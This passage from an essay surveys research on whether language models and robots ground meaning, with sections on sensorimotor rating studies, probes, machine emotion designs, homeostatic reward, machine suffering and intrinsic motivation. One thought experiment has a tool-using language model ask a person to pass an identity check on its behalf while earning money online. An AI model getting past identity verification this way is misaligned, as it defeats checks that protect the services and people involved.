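*Meaning and understanding in large language models* also discusses what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding determines whether a model's states can be true or false of anything, which is less than many people want from it. Part of the disagreement with Bender and Koller comes from different definitions. A model's state could refer to windows even if the model can't work out what a speaker is trying to achieve by mentioning one.

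### Rating flowers with and without a nose

Experiments can measure how closely a model's concepts resemble people's, though they can't measure reference directly. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four models with people on about 4,400 English words. The human ratings came from two surveys. In one, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a concept through each of six senses, including interoception, and through actions with five parts of the body.

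GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. The models received nearly the same instructions as the human participants. Asking the models how much they experienced something through a sense kept producing the reply that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much humans experience it instead.

Two people never agree perfectly, so Xu and colleagues compared how well a model agreed with a person to how well two people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no credible evidence that the model agreed less well with a person than another person did.

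| Model | Training input | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text, images and video | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 did parts of the task very well. Its ratings of how pleasant words are had a correlation of 0.90 with the average human ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But neither text-only model reached the human standard for any sense or body part.

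The researchers also used representational similarity analysis to compare how the words relate to one another. In an invented example, a person rates pasta 2 for smell and 5 for taste, noodles 2 and 4, and roses 5 and 0. Treated as coordinates, these ratings put pasta 1 unit from noodles and about 5.8 from roses, and noodles 5 from roses. The researchers calculated such distances for every pair of words, once from a person's ratings and once from a model's, and correlated the two lists. A model could give different ratings from a person and still score well if its distances were in the same order. Similarity was again highest for the non-sensorimotor ratings. For the two OpenAI models, it was lower for the senses and much lower for actions. For the two Google models, it was about equally low for both.

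Images may explain some of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, which was greatest on the dimensions that people associate with vision, such as how easy a thing is to imagine. The strength of that association accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, but only 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The models in each pair also differed in many other ways, and the companies have not published the details. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that takes only text, performs about as well as GPT-4. This suggests that better training on text can close at least some of the gap.

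The ratings are also better evidence about how rich a model's concepts are than about whether those concepts refer to anything. A model that gives flowers a poor rating for smell has made a mistake about human experience, and it could hardly be mistaken about flowers unless its word "flower" referred to them.

### Two follow-ups from 2026

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a model's ratings without giving it new sensory input. They trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of English words and tested it on 1,572 words. The similarity between its distances and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the similarity for English words, to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the similarity for actions rose too, from 0.105 to 0.345.

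These gains suggest that the model learned more than a list of answers. However, when Wu and colleagues presented the sensory information as questions and answers instead of ratings, the model improved much less at giving ratings, so it may have partly learned how people use the rating scale. GPT-4o-mini also takes images, so this does not test text alone. Before the extra training, its ratings for vision correlated slightly negatively with people's (−0.08), so training on images does not guarantee humanlike ratings even for vision.

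A model may supply information when asked for it and still not use it otherwise. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". People tend to mention feelings, situations and other people. The models' answers included feelings much less often and contained more verbal associations. When the researchers counted the kinds of properties given for each word, the best model's counts correlated with people's at about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did not reliably match people better, and the models' answers resembled one another more than they resembled people's.

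The original participants responded to German words, while the models received English translations. This might explain some of the difference, but a second experiment with different words and a different way of sorting the answers gave a similar result, 0.33 compared with 0.91. When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 given dimensions, such as colour, taste and emotion, the best correlation was 0.76, not far below the human figure of about 0.89.

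Some of the 21 models take images, so a lack of images can't fully explain the gap. The gap may partly reflect style, because a model trained as a helpful assistant may answer an open question with something like a dictionary entry. Even so, a model's ratings can make its concepts look more human than its open-ended answers do.

### Colours, cities and probes

Long before these studies, researchers had noticed that text contains rough information about where places are. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan used newspaper articles to estimate the locations of the 50 largest cities in the United States. Cities near each other tend to appear in similar contexts, so a simple statistical method could place them roughly correctly relative to one another.

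Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later looked for such a map inside language models. They gave the Llama 2 models tens of thousands of place names and recorded the vectors that resulted. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that tries to read a fact from a vector. For latitude, a linear probe has the form

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b,

where the h's are the numbers in the vector, ŷ is the predicted latitude, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on places whose latitude the researchers know. A probe with as many weights as places could fit almost any set of vectors, so the real test is whether it works for places left out of its training. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) describes a similar approach for the senses, predicting 11 human sensorimotor ratings from the vectors of more than 34,000 words.

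A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Altering the states of the Othello network was informative because it tested whether the network used them. Chlapanis and colleagues ran a similar test on Google's Gemma models. They found internal features that tracked categories such as "social" and "sensorimotor", and strengthening a feature made the model mention more properties of that kind.

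A probe also can't show what a state refers to, because the researchers supply the labels. If they reversed the sign of every longitude, so that east became west, they could reverse the sign of every weight and of b to get a probe that predicts the new longitudes equally well. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show which direction the model's states represent as east.

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' vectors for colour words with a standard colour space, in which distances between colours reflect how different they look. The two arrangements matched significantly, and better for warm colours than for cool ones. Evidently, the way people write about colours reflects how those colours look.

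But Newman's objection applies to such a match. Suppose 12 hues stand at equal distances around a circle. We can turn the circle to any of 12 positions, with or without flipping it, so there are 24 ways to pair the words with the hues that preserve every distance. Some of them pair the word for red with green. Real colour space is less regular, so far fewer pairings would fit it well. Even if only one did, the words would match any other set of things with the same relations equally well. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) distinguishes relational grounding, which concerns the structure of relations among representations, from referential grounding. The colour results are evidence of relational grounding.

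A few examples may be enough to connect the structure to a particular domain. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick described small grid worlds to language models and gave them examples of "left". The largest model could often work out related words, such as "right". This fits Harnad's point that a few grounded words can support many others, although the grids were also text.

### What people born blind know about colour

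People blind from birth learn about colour mainly from what others tell them. In 1978 Gloria Marmor asked people who had become blind very early in life to judge, from names alone, how similar different colours were. Their judgements formed a rough colour wheel, much as the language models' vectors did.

In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people born blind, and two groups of sighted people, to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. The blind participants seemed to work out an animal's appearance from other things they knew, such as what kind of animal it was and where it lived, rather than from remembered descriptions. If they had relied on descriptions, they would probably have agreed with sighted people about colour too, because sighted people found it the easiest of these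 features to put into words.

In a 2021 study by Kim, Bedny and others, blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that a banana is yellow. But both groups reasoned about colour in the same way. For example, both thought two bananas were more likely to share a colour than two cars were. Language seems to convey why things have their colours better than it conveys which colours they have.

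These results count against the idea that speakers can refer only to properties they have perceived. A blind person who says that fire engines are red has said something true about their colour. Chalmers similarly argues that names connect us to things we have never encountered.

The comparison with language models is limited because people born blind have other senses. They can feel a cat's fur, hear where it is, and pick it up. They learned most of their words while touching, moving and talking with others who could correct them, so they can understand colour words through a large vocabulary that is directly grounded. In Harnad's terms, they are closer to someone learning a second language from a dictionary than to someone learning a first. A text-only model has no senses. It also needs much more language. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of 20,000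 years of human reading. Language can do a great deal to make up for one missing sense in blind people, but it remains unclear whether it could make up for the absence of all of them.

### How much does language itself supply?

*How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2026) argues that text gives a system a lot to learn from. A vocabulary contains distinctions that many generations worked out and that hardly anyone could invent alone. For instance, people who grow up without number words struggle with exact quantities even when everyone around them uses numbers. Training a network to predict text well therefore pushes it toward learning what produced the text, which is the world as people perceive and divide it up.

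They support this partly with work by Raja Marjieh and colleagues, who asked GPT models to judge how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes were. The models' judgements correlated with people's in all six domains tested, and reproduced the colour wheel. Training on images gave GPT-4 no particular advantage with colour, which is further reason to doubt that images explain most of its success in the study by Xu and colleagues.

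Lupyan and colleagues also draw on experiments with people. Categories are easier to learn when they have names, even if learners see the same examples. People who have lost language after a stroke can find it hard to recognise that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. This is good evidence that language helps to organise concepts. But all these people can see, so the experiments don't show whether language can replace perception, as it would have to in a text-only model.

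Compression also loses detail. The word "yellow" covers thousands of shades, and writers rarely mention what every reader already knows, such as which muscles move when someone kicks a ball. That may be why text-only models do well on the relations between colours, which affect how people use colour words, but do badly at judging how much a concept involves the legs or hands. Xu and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the poor results on actions, the other being that concepts of action depend more on having a body.

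### People who perceive by report

All the text in these experiments was written before the model used it, so it contains no information about what is happening now. But text can also carry live information. In *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, Schubert imagines "sensory mimics", people who receive only verbal reports in place of one of their senses.

Bob has gone deaf but can still speak. His glasses have microphones, and they display what people say and describe other sounds, such as a car approaching or a song on the radio. He holds ordinary conversations, complains about a noisy motorbike and tells people that they needn't shout. Alice is blind, and her glasses quietly speak descriptions of what is in front of her. She greets a friend and asks about her new haircut. Their remarks are true and rest on reliable information, so neither of them is lying. But Bob hears nothing, and he would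 probably admit it if asked directly.

Bob's belief that a motorbike is passing is about a real motorbike, and it is false if the glasses have made a mistake. So a state can have content about the present even if the information arrives as words. The capped robot could also benefit if someone typed in the positions of the desks, as long as it could connect the words to its map. Bob can easily connect the words to motorbikes because he can see, has a body and remembers what motorbikes sound like. A language model receiving live reports would lack that background, so Bob's case doesn't show that reports alone would be enough.

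Schubert uses the mimics mainly to argue about feeling. Bob and his glasses receive the same sounds as a person with normal hearing and extract much the same facts, yet Bob has no sensation of sound. Moving the microphones and processors into his skull would not change this if the results still reached him as writing. Schubert proposes that sensation requires working memory to combine the symbolic description with the changing sensory pattern it came from. A hearing person has the thought "motorbike" together with the roar, while Bob gets only the description.

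According to this proposal, a text-only model could talk about sounds and colours very well without having any sensation of them. A robot with a microphone might also lack these sensations if its sensors passed on only descriptions. The proposal is speculative, and the mimics are weaker evidence for it in machines than in people. Bob can tell us that the sounds have gone because he used to hear, but a machine that had only ever received descriptions would have nothing to compare them with.

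## How needs and emotions tell an agent what to do next

When Bob's glasses signal an approaching car, he steps back from the kerb because he doesn't want it to hit him. The robot that imagined two rooms had no such reason to do anything. In their chapter of AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005), Stening, Jacobsson and Ziemke admit that it acted independently of any needs it might have had. It could imagine a corner or a corridor, but neither was better for it than the other.

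### From imagined futures to a preference

An agent can form a preference among imagined futures by scoring each one. Suppose the capped robot predicts that one route leads to its charger and another to the window. If the charger scores 10 and the window scores 4, the robot can take the route with the higher score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a score of 7 for the charger would lead to the same choice.

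The size of the scores matters when the predictions are uncertain. Suppose a free charger scores 10, an occupied one scores 0, and another robot occupies the charger half the time. Going to the charger then scores 5 on average, which is still higher than going to the window. If a free charger scored only 7, the average would be 3.5 and the robot would go to the window. An agent also needs some way to stop imagining and act, because it could always consider one more future.

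### Choosing a dish

In another chapter of the AISB volume, Aleksander, Mercedes Lahnstein and Rabinder Lee turn Aleksander's planning and emotion axioms into a mechanism with four modules. One holds what the agent perceives and another holds what it remembers or imagines. An emotion module evaluates the imagined states, and an action module drives the muscles. Each imagined state consists of an action, the remembered result of that action, and the emotions that went with the result.

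In one example, a diner reads a menu. The word "pizza" brings to mind eating a pizza, its taste, and some pleasure mixed with guilt. The emotion module adds up the values of these emotions to get the dish's "wantedness". Pizza scores 3 for pleasure and 0 for lack of guilt, for a total of 3. Pasta scores 2 and 0, and salad scores 1 and 1, so each totals 2.

The module then adds a random number, which is how many of ten neurons happen to be on. If the sum reaches a threshold of 7, the module sends a signal that freezes the imagined state and passes its action to the action module. Otherwise the diner considers the next dish. Pizza needs at least four neurons to be on. If each neuron is equally likely to be on or off, the probability of this is

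(210 + 252 + 210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1024 ≈ 0.83.

Pasta and salad each need at least five, which has a probability of about 0.62.

These are the probabilities for a single look at each dish. If undecided diners keep going round the menu in the order pizza, pasta, salad, and are equally likely to start with any dish, about 43 per cent end up with pizza, 31 per cent with salad and 26 per cent with pasta. Diners choose salad more often than pasta, even though the two have the same score, because salad comes after a dish that diners often pass over.

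Aleksander, Lahnstein and Lee compare the threshold to a mood. A hungry, relaxed diner has a low threshold and decides quickly, while an anxious one has a high threshold and takes longer. A high threshold also makes the choice depend more on the scores. With a threshold of 9, the chance of choosing pizza at a single look falls to 38 per cent and that of choosing pasta to 17 per cent, so pizza is 2.2 times as likely as pasta, compared with 1.3 times at the earlier, lower threshold.

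The same mechanism can produce an action when there is no preference. In Benjamin Libet's experiments, people lifted a finger whenever they felt like it, and no moment was better than any other. In the model, only the random number is left, and it reaches 7 about 17 per cent of the time. A capped robot with this mechanism might start moving without preferring another place to its current one.

The numbers in the menu example are illustrative. The three researchers leave open how an agent learns its evaluations, but they think some evaluations are innate, such as the fear that babies a few hours old show when a large object moves towards them. Aleksander also suggests that the structures that evaluate perceived and imagined events may be innate. If so, even an agent with no sensory past could find one future better than another, provided it could imagine them.

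### Two loops and a veto

Murray Shanahan's design, also in the AISB volume, has one loop for reacting and another for imagining. In the reactive loop, the robot's camera image prompts an action in the world, which changes the image. The imagining loop stays inside the robot and uses predicted images instead.

Each action the robot could take has a salience, a number that measures how strongly the system favours it. One part of the system, modelled on the amygdala, adjusts the salience according to learned associations with reward or punishment. Another part, modelled on the basal ganglia, selects the most salient action but blocks it until its salience passes a threshold.

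Suppose the threshold is 8, turning right has a salience of 6, and turning left has a salience of 5. The robot does neither, because both are below the threshold. If it then imagines turning left and predicts an image that it associates with reward, the salience of turning left might rise to 9, and the robot would turn left. Here imagining has changed which action has the highest salience and lifted the veto, but at other times it may change nothing.

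Shanahan built the system from almost 40,000 weightless neurons, the type Aleksander uses, and more than three million connections. It controls a simulated Khepera robot with a 64 by 64 pixel camera in a world of coloured cylinders. Each new image enters the imagining loop through a buffer that quickly fades, so the loop can run for a while on its own predictions.

These offline states can influence what this robot does, unlike the predictions of the robot with two rooms. On Shea's theory, they would have content if imagining reliably helped the robot reach rewards and avoid punishments because its predictions were right.

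### Pleasant thoughts and likely ones

In Haikonen's machine, engineers wire certain sensory inputs to count as good or bad, pleasant or unpleasant. The machine accepts or approaches what is good, rejects or withdraws from what is bad, continues what is pleasant, and stops what is unpleasant. It associates these values with whatever else it perceives at the time. If it later recalls or imagines the same thing, the value returns and affects its attention and decisions. The machine imagines with the same circuits it uses to perceive, so it doesn't need a second system to evaluate what it imagines.

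Several possible thoughts compete at any moment, and the most intense one wins and spreads through the whole system. Both bodily needs and perceptions can prompt these thoughts, so a robot with a low battery could think of its charger even if nothing in view reminded it. If a line of thought fails, the machine returns to the starting point and tries another, remembering what it has already tried.

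However, pleasantness is a poor guide to what is possible. Haikonen can imagine drinking bad coffee or being a king that afternoon, and although being a king is more pleasant, only the coffee is likely. A machine could check an imagined event against its memories, but it may be unable to tell memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. Haikonen therefore suggests labelling each memory as true or make-believe. These labels would be especially important to an agent whose senses had been off for a long time, because most of its recent memories would be of things it had imagined.

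### A robot that imagines where to look

*The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines* (Gamez, 2008) describes a network of spiking neurons, which communicate by brief pulses as real neurons do. The network controls the eye movements of SIMNOS, a simulated robot modelled on the human skeleton and muscles. It has separate layers for red and blue stimuli, and others for emotion, inhibition and movement. The network learns how its movements affect what it sees, and uses this to "imagine" the results of different eye movements and avoid stimuli that have a bad effect on its "emotions" (both sets of quotation marks are Gamez's).

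The four designs compare as follows:

| Design | What the agent rehearses | What scores it | How the score reaches action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander, Lahnstein and Lee | An action and its remembered result | The total value of the remembered emotions | If the score plus a random number reaches a threshold, the imagined action goes to the muscles |
| Shanahan | A chain of actions and predicted images | Learned associations with reward or punishment | The score changes the salience of actions, and the system vetoes any action below a threshold |
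| Haikonen | Competing thoughts and imagined scenes | Good or bad and pleasant or unpleasant values, originally wired to sensory inputs | The values guide attention, approach and withdrawal, and whether the machine continues |
| Gamez | Eye movements and what the robot would see | An "emotion" layer | The robot avoids looking at stimuli with a bad effect |

In all four designs, the scoring can continue when the senses are off, as long as the agent can still imagine. But the scores depend on earlier learning or on wiring, so none of the designs explains how a network with random connections and no history could come to prefer anything.

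### Predicting which of its states are conscious

Gamez also uses the SIMNOS network to demonstrate a method for predicting a machine's conscious states. The first step is to find which parts of the network represent something. Gamez does this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activity of some neurons reduces our uncertainty about something else, such as the visual input or the position of the eye. A researcher would have to do this before turning off the camera, while there is still visual input to compare, and then look for the same patterns afterwards.

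Gamez then uses each of three theories of consciousness to predict what the network experiences at a given moment, if anything. According to Giulio Tononi's theory, a group of neurons is conscious to the extent that it integrates information. Roughly, its parts affect one another too much for the group to be divided into two independent halves. Aleksander's theory requires depictions, along with mechanisms for the other axioms. Thomas Metzinger's theory lists constraints, including belonging to a unified model of the present world. Gamez records the predictions in XML, a computer-readable format, because ordinary words for human experience could be misleading when applied to a robot.

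Calculating integration exactly is impractical, because any group of neurons might be the most integrated. A network of n neurons has 2^n possible groups, which is more than 10^30 for only 100 neurons. Gamez therefore uses approximations.

The method shows what each theory implies about a particular network, which is an advance on asking in general whether robots could be conscious. But it can't show which theory is right. If Tononi's theory implied that an imagined red object was conscious and Metzinger's implied that it was not, examining the network more closely would not resolve the disagreement.

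### Hunger as a distance

An engineer or a history of learning decides what counts as good for these robots. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out in 2014, derives rewards from the state of the agent's body. An internal variable h, such as blood sugar or battery charge, has a set point h*, the level at which it should be. In the simplest version, the agent's drive is its distance from the set point, and its reward is the fall in that distance:

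d(h) = |h* − h|

reward = d(before) − d(after).

Suppose the set point is 10 and a meal raises the variable from 6 to 8. Its distance from the set point falls from 4 to 2, so the reward is 2. If the next meal raises it from 8 to 13, the distance rises from 2 to 3 and the reward is −1, so eating too much is bad for the agent.

With absolute distance from an ideal level of 10, going from 6 to 8 is worth the same as going from 8 to 10. Keramati and Gutkin allow other measures of distance, which can make food more rewarding to a hungrier agent. With squared distance, for example, going from 6 to 8 is worth 16 − 4 = 12, while going from 8 to 10 is worth only 4.

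We might worry that such an agent could collect more reward by starving itself first. If it goes from 6 to 2 and then to 8, it gets −4 and then 6, for a total of 2, exactly as if it had gone straight from 6 to 8. Going hungry becomes a bad strategy if later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and d(t) for the distance at time t, the total reward is

d(0) − (1 − γ)[d(1) + γd(2) + γ²d(3) + …].

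The agent can't change its starting distance d(0), so it can increase the total only by keeping the later distances small. Seeking reward is therefore the same task as staying near the set point.

An agent needs interoception to calculate these rewards, so the capped robot still has something at stake as long as its battery gauge works. If someone disconnects the gauge as well, the robot could estimate its charge from how far it has driven, but it could no longer check that estimate. If the gauge sticks at 10, the robot will have no drive to recharge, however low the battery gets.

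### Meaning for a system that must keep itself going

A thermostat has a set point too, and it acts to bring the room's temperature closer to it. But changing the set point from 20 degrees to 5 doesn't harm the thermostat. This suggests a set point alone doesn't make anything matter to a system. According to the enactive approach of Francisco Varela, Ezequiel Di Paolo and others, things have meaning only for a system that must keep itself in existence.

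Torrance explains this approach in the AISB volume. A living cell is autopoietic, meaning it maintains itself by exchanging material with its surroundings and keeping up a boundary with them. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to stay alive, and no observer has to assign sugar that value. A flat battery, by contrast, does not destroy the office robot. Someone can charge it a month later, and its network will work as before.

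Torrance uses these ideas to criticise a "thin" conception of feeling, which treats it like the shine on a patent leather shoe, something we can imagine removing without changing the rest of the shoe. Critics of machine consciousness imagine, in the same way, a machine with all the right processing and no feeling. Torrance thinks many defenders of machine consciousness share this conception, because they respond by explaining feeling away or setting it aside. On the "thick" conception he prefers, feeling belongs to the life of an embodied being with its own perspective and purposes, and we can't coherently remove it and leave everything else in place.

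Torrance does not rule out conscious machines, but he thinks they may be much further away than many researchers believe. Researchers also disagree about whether anything that isn't biological could be autopoietic. He reports that Di Paolo considers artificial autopoietic agents a reasonable research goal but does not seem to claim that a computational one could be conscious.

If the enactive claim is right, things can still matter to an animal in complete darkness, because it is still keeping itself alive. I find this more convincing as an account of value than of content in general. The claim explains why sugar matters to a bacterium, but not why one state in an animal's brain means "to the left" and another means "to the right". It is also unclear how staying alive could give a mathematician's thought about prime numbers its content.

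Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to state similar conditions in terms that engineers could use. In their account, an agent is vulnerable if events in the world can damage its senses, its ability to act or its way of choosing actions. It is mortal if it can enter a state from which it cannot recover. Ordinary training doesn't make an agent mortal, because the program resets the agent and its environment after each failure. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a mortal agent would have a drive to maintain itself, which would give it priorities.

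On this account, the agent need not be alive. Even a simulated agent could be somewhat vulnerable if, for example, it had to find a resource to keep its vision sharp. However, Christov-Moore and colleagues propose a framework but report no experiment. The office robot is also hard to classify, because it can't recover from a flat battery by itself but an engineer can easily restart it.

### Can a designed goal do the same work?

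*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) argues that an agent can be motivated without a body. It defines intelligence as having motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and the ability to learn from experience. Motivation requires an agent to rank what it perceives as better or worse for some goal. A system that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, so the ranking has to come from outside the symbols. Human feedback could provide it, for example, and the environment could be entirely digital.

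One reply to the enactive approach is that survival is only one difficult, long-lasting goal in a complicated environment, and another sufficiently difficult goal could require just as much intelligence. In a thought experiment, a language model with tools has to earn a certain amount of money online by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, works out which ones earn the most, and asks a cooperative person to do things it can't do, such as pass an identity check.

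This is a good argument that motivated behaviour doesn't depend on staying alive. A learned value function could rank such an agent's possible futures as hunger ranks an animal's. But Ma and Narayanan say that a program that doesn't care and only follows instructions could be intelligent, and they count feeling, consciousness and the ability to set new goals as human properties. They therefore leave open whether anything would matter to the agent. A person chose its goal, and it could keep running even if it earned nothing.

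One could object that natural selection gave animals their goals much as engineers give goals to machines. An enactivist can answer that the important difference is whether the agent depends on its goals to exist, not where the goals came from. A bacterium soon dies if it stops pursuing its goals, whereas the online agent may not depend on its goal for anything. This suggests that a designed value function can explain what an agent does next, but that it may take more to make the outcome good or bad for the agent.

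Ma and Narayanan also reject the suggestion that computers are already embodied, on the grounds that the same computation could run on different hardware. That is true of the abstract computation, but the enactive claim is about particular systems that have to keep going, and a particular computer stops running when it loses power. Their argument also does little to show how the sealed network could have values, since they say values must come from connections to things in the agent's environment, and the network has no such connections.

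### Knowing what is good for the body and acting on it

*Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents* tests the step from predicting bodily effects to acting on them. An agent moves around a 15 by 15 grid. Its observations get clearer towards the right, and conditions get better for its simulated body towards the top. At each step, a hidden measure of bodily viability, u, changes to

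0.995u − 0.002 − 0.001m + 0.05A,

where m is 1 if the agent moved and 0 if it stayed, and A runs from about 0.5 in the top row to −0.5 in the bottom row. From u = 0, an agent that stays put gains 0.023 in the top row and loses 0.027 in the bottom row. It receives only a compressed reading of u.

For each action, the agent learns to predict how u would change if it repeated that action for several steps. A formula then turns a score v for each action a, based on these predictions, into a preference:

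q(a) = exp(v(a)/T) / (the sum of exp(v(b)/T) over all five actions b).

A lower temperature T makes the preference favour the best-scoring action more strongly. Training then moves the agent's actual choices closer to these preferences. The paper calls this link conation.

Pae trained 30 agents with conation and 30 without. Towards the end of training, the median agent with conation spent 69 per cent of its time in the top right ninth of the grid, where conditions were best in both respects, compared with 38 per cent for the median agent without it. Agents without conation also spent more time in the bottom third, 15 per cent compared with 2 per cent. Yet both groups had learned to predict accurately how moving up or down would affect their bodies, so an agent can predict what would be good for its body without acting on the prediction.

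The result is not very surprising, since conation trains the agent to act on those predictions. It is more useful as evidence of how little it takes to connect a prediction to an action. The agent doesn't have to maintain itself in the enactive sense, because nothing in the equations makes a low u damage its network or its senses. Higher viability counts as better because the designer wrote the formula that way. That supports Ma and Narayanan's view of motivated behaviour, but it doesn't show that the outcome matters to the agent.

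Pae also tested whether a bodily disturbance has lasting effects. In trained agents, a series of shocks lowered u for 20 steps. Afterwards, the slowly changing internal state that affects how the agent processes its observations still differed from that of agents without the shocks. The median difference was 0.25 in the full design, but only 0.04 when Pae blocked the route from the body's prediction errors to that state. Pae does not claim that the agent is conscious.

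The experiment doesn't show how an agent would behave if it could sense only its own body, because the agent always had its view of the grid. The bodily input also includes a noisy signal of how good each of the four neighbouring cells would be for the body. This works more like smell than hunger, since it carries information about the surroundings. A better test of an agent cut off from the world would remove both this signal and the view of the grid, leaving only the reading of u.

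### Suffering with the senses off

People can be terrified in a nightmare, so bad human experiences don't require much sensory input. If any machine's bad states are felt, the designs in this section suggest that they could also occur without much of it. Haikonen's machine would bring back the unpleasant value of a collision whenever it recalled one, and a homeostatic robot would still register a low battery with its camera covered.

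Metzinger argued in 2003 that suffering begins when a conscious system has a model of itself that is available throughout the system, because its failures and inner conflicts then become its own. He concluded that serious academic research should not create, or even risk creating, such self-models in machines. In the AISB volume, Torrance calls this conclusion somewhat extreme but worth considering, and complains that most discussion of machine consciousness has left out its ethics.

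Metzinger's 2021 paper *Artificial Suffering* called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at synthetic phenomenology or knowingly risks producing it. He argued that we might create a great deal of suffering before we know how to recognise it. Christov-Moore and colleagues, by contrast, want to build vulnerable, mortal agents because they expect such agents to be better at caring for others. If those agents turned out to be conscious, their vulnerability could also make them suffer.

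One objection to a moratorium is that nobody knows exactly which research it should cover. The theories that Gamez applied to SIMNOS could give conflicting answers about whether a given network is conscious. Nor can we tell from the numbers inside a machine whether its states are bad. Suppose an engineer replaces a robot's distance from its set point with a "well-being" score equal to 10 minus that distance. A change that would have lowered the distance from 4 to 2 now raises the score from 6 to 8. The reward is still 2 and the robot behaves exactly as before, even though its internal number now measures how good things are instead of how bad.

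This uncertainty makes it hard to apply a ban, but also hard to be confident that a particular machine isn't suffering. Covering a robot's camera is not a safe way to prevent suffering. If a low battery did feel bad to the robot, it would still feel bad with the camera covered, and the robot would have more trouble reaching the charger.

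## Curiosity and other motives that need no outside reward

A robot with a covered camera can still look for its charger if it senses that its battery is low. If its battery gauge fails too, it needs a motive that doesn't come from its body. Intrinsic motivation is a drive that an agent computes from its own predictions or options, without any outside reward. Researchers have proposed several such drives, including empowerment, curiosity and expected free energy, mostly for agents whose senses work.

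Suppose a robot in the middle of an office has four actions. Action A takes it to the charger, B to the window, C to a desk and D to the door. With good sensors, it gets a different reading in each place. With poorer ones, it gets one reading at the charger and the window, and another at the desk and the door. With its sensors covered, it gets the same reading everywhere.

### Empowerment

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a measure of how well prepared an agent is. Empowerment is the most that the agent's actions could tell us about its later sensor readings:

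empowerment = max I(A; S).

Here A is the action, S is the later reading, and I is their mutual information. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could assign probabilities to its actions. In a world without randomness, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce. The robot's empowerment is therefore log₂ 4 = 2 bits with good sensors, log₂ 2 = 1 bit with poorer ones, and log₂ 1 = 0 with the caps on. It can still reach four places then, but it can't tell them apart.

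Taking the maximum matters when many actions do the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 have one effect and the last has another. If the agent picks actions uniformly at random, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could choose the last action half the time.

Empowerment gives a value to each situation, so an agent that maximises it chooses actions by the situations they lead to. In a grid maze where the agent can move in four directions or stay put, it can reach five cells in one step from an open area, so its empowerment there is about 2.3 bits. In a dead end it can only stay or back out, so its empowerment is 1 bit and it does better to leave.

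An agent with poor senses prefers places where it can sense the effects of its actions. If the office robot's sensors worked only in the light near the window, it would tend to stay there. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends the measure to groups of agents, and its formula includes a sensor that determines what each agent tries to control. An agent that senses its position but not its speed will try to control its position. Losing a sense can therefore change an agent's goals as well as its knowledge.

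Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death. A robot that could foresee the caps would have a reason to avoid them, but once they were on, it would have no reason to prefer any of its four actions. However, if it could remove the caps, for example by scraping them off against the desk, some longer sequences of actions would lead to different readings, and its empowerment over that many steps would be above zero.

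### Curiosity and the noise trap

An agent that maximises empowerment doesn't necessarily explore. Salge and colleagues point out that it can be satisfied with a place where its empowerment is high even if it knows little about the surroundings. Curiosity rewards learning instead. In its simplest form, the reward is the prediction error,

reward = (actual reading − predicted reading)².

At first the office robot predicts badly, so it gets a reward wherever it goes. As it learns the four readings, the rewards fall to zero. With poorer sensors it has only two readings to learn, so the rewards run out sooner. Under the caps, it soon predicts the one remaining reading perfectly and gets no more reward for curiosity.

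Prediction error as a reward has a well-known flaw called the noisy-TV problem. Suppose a screen by the window shows 0 or 1 at random. The robot's best prediction is always 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 however long it watches. Its errors elsewhere fall to zero, so it ends up watching the screen.

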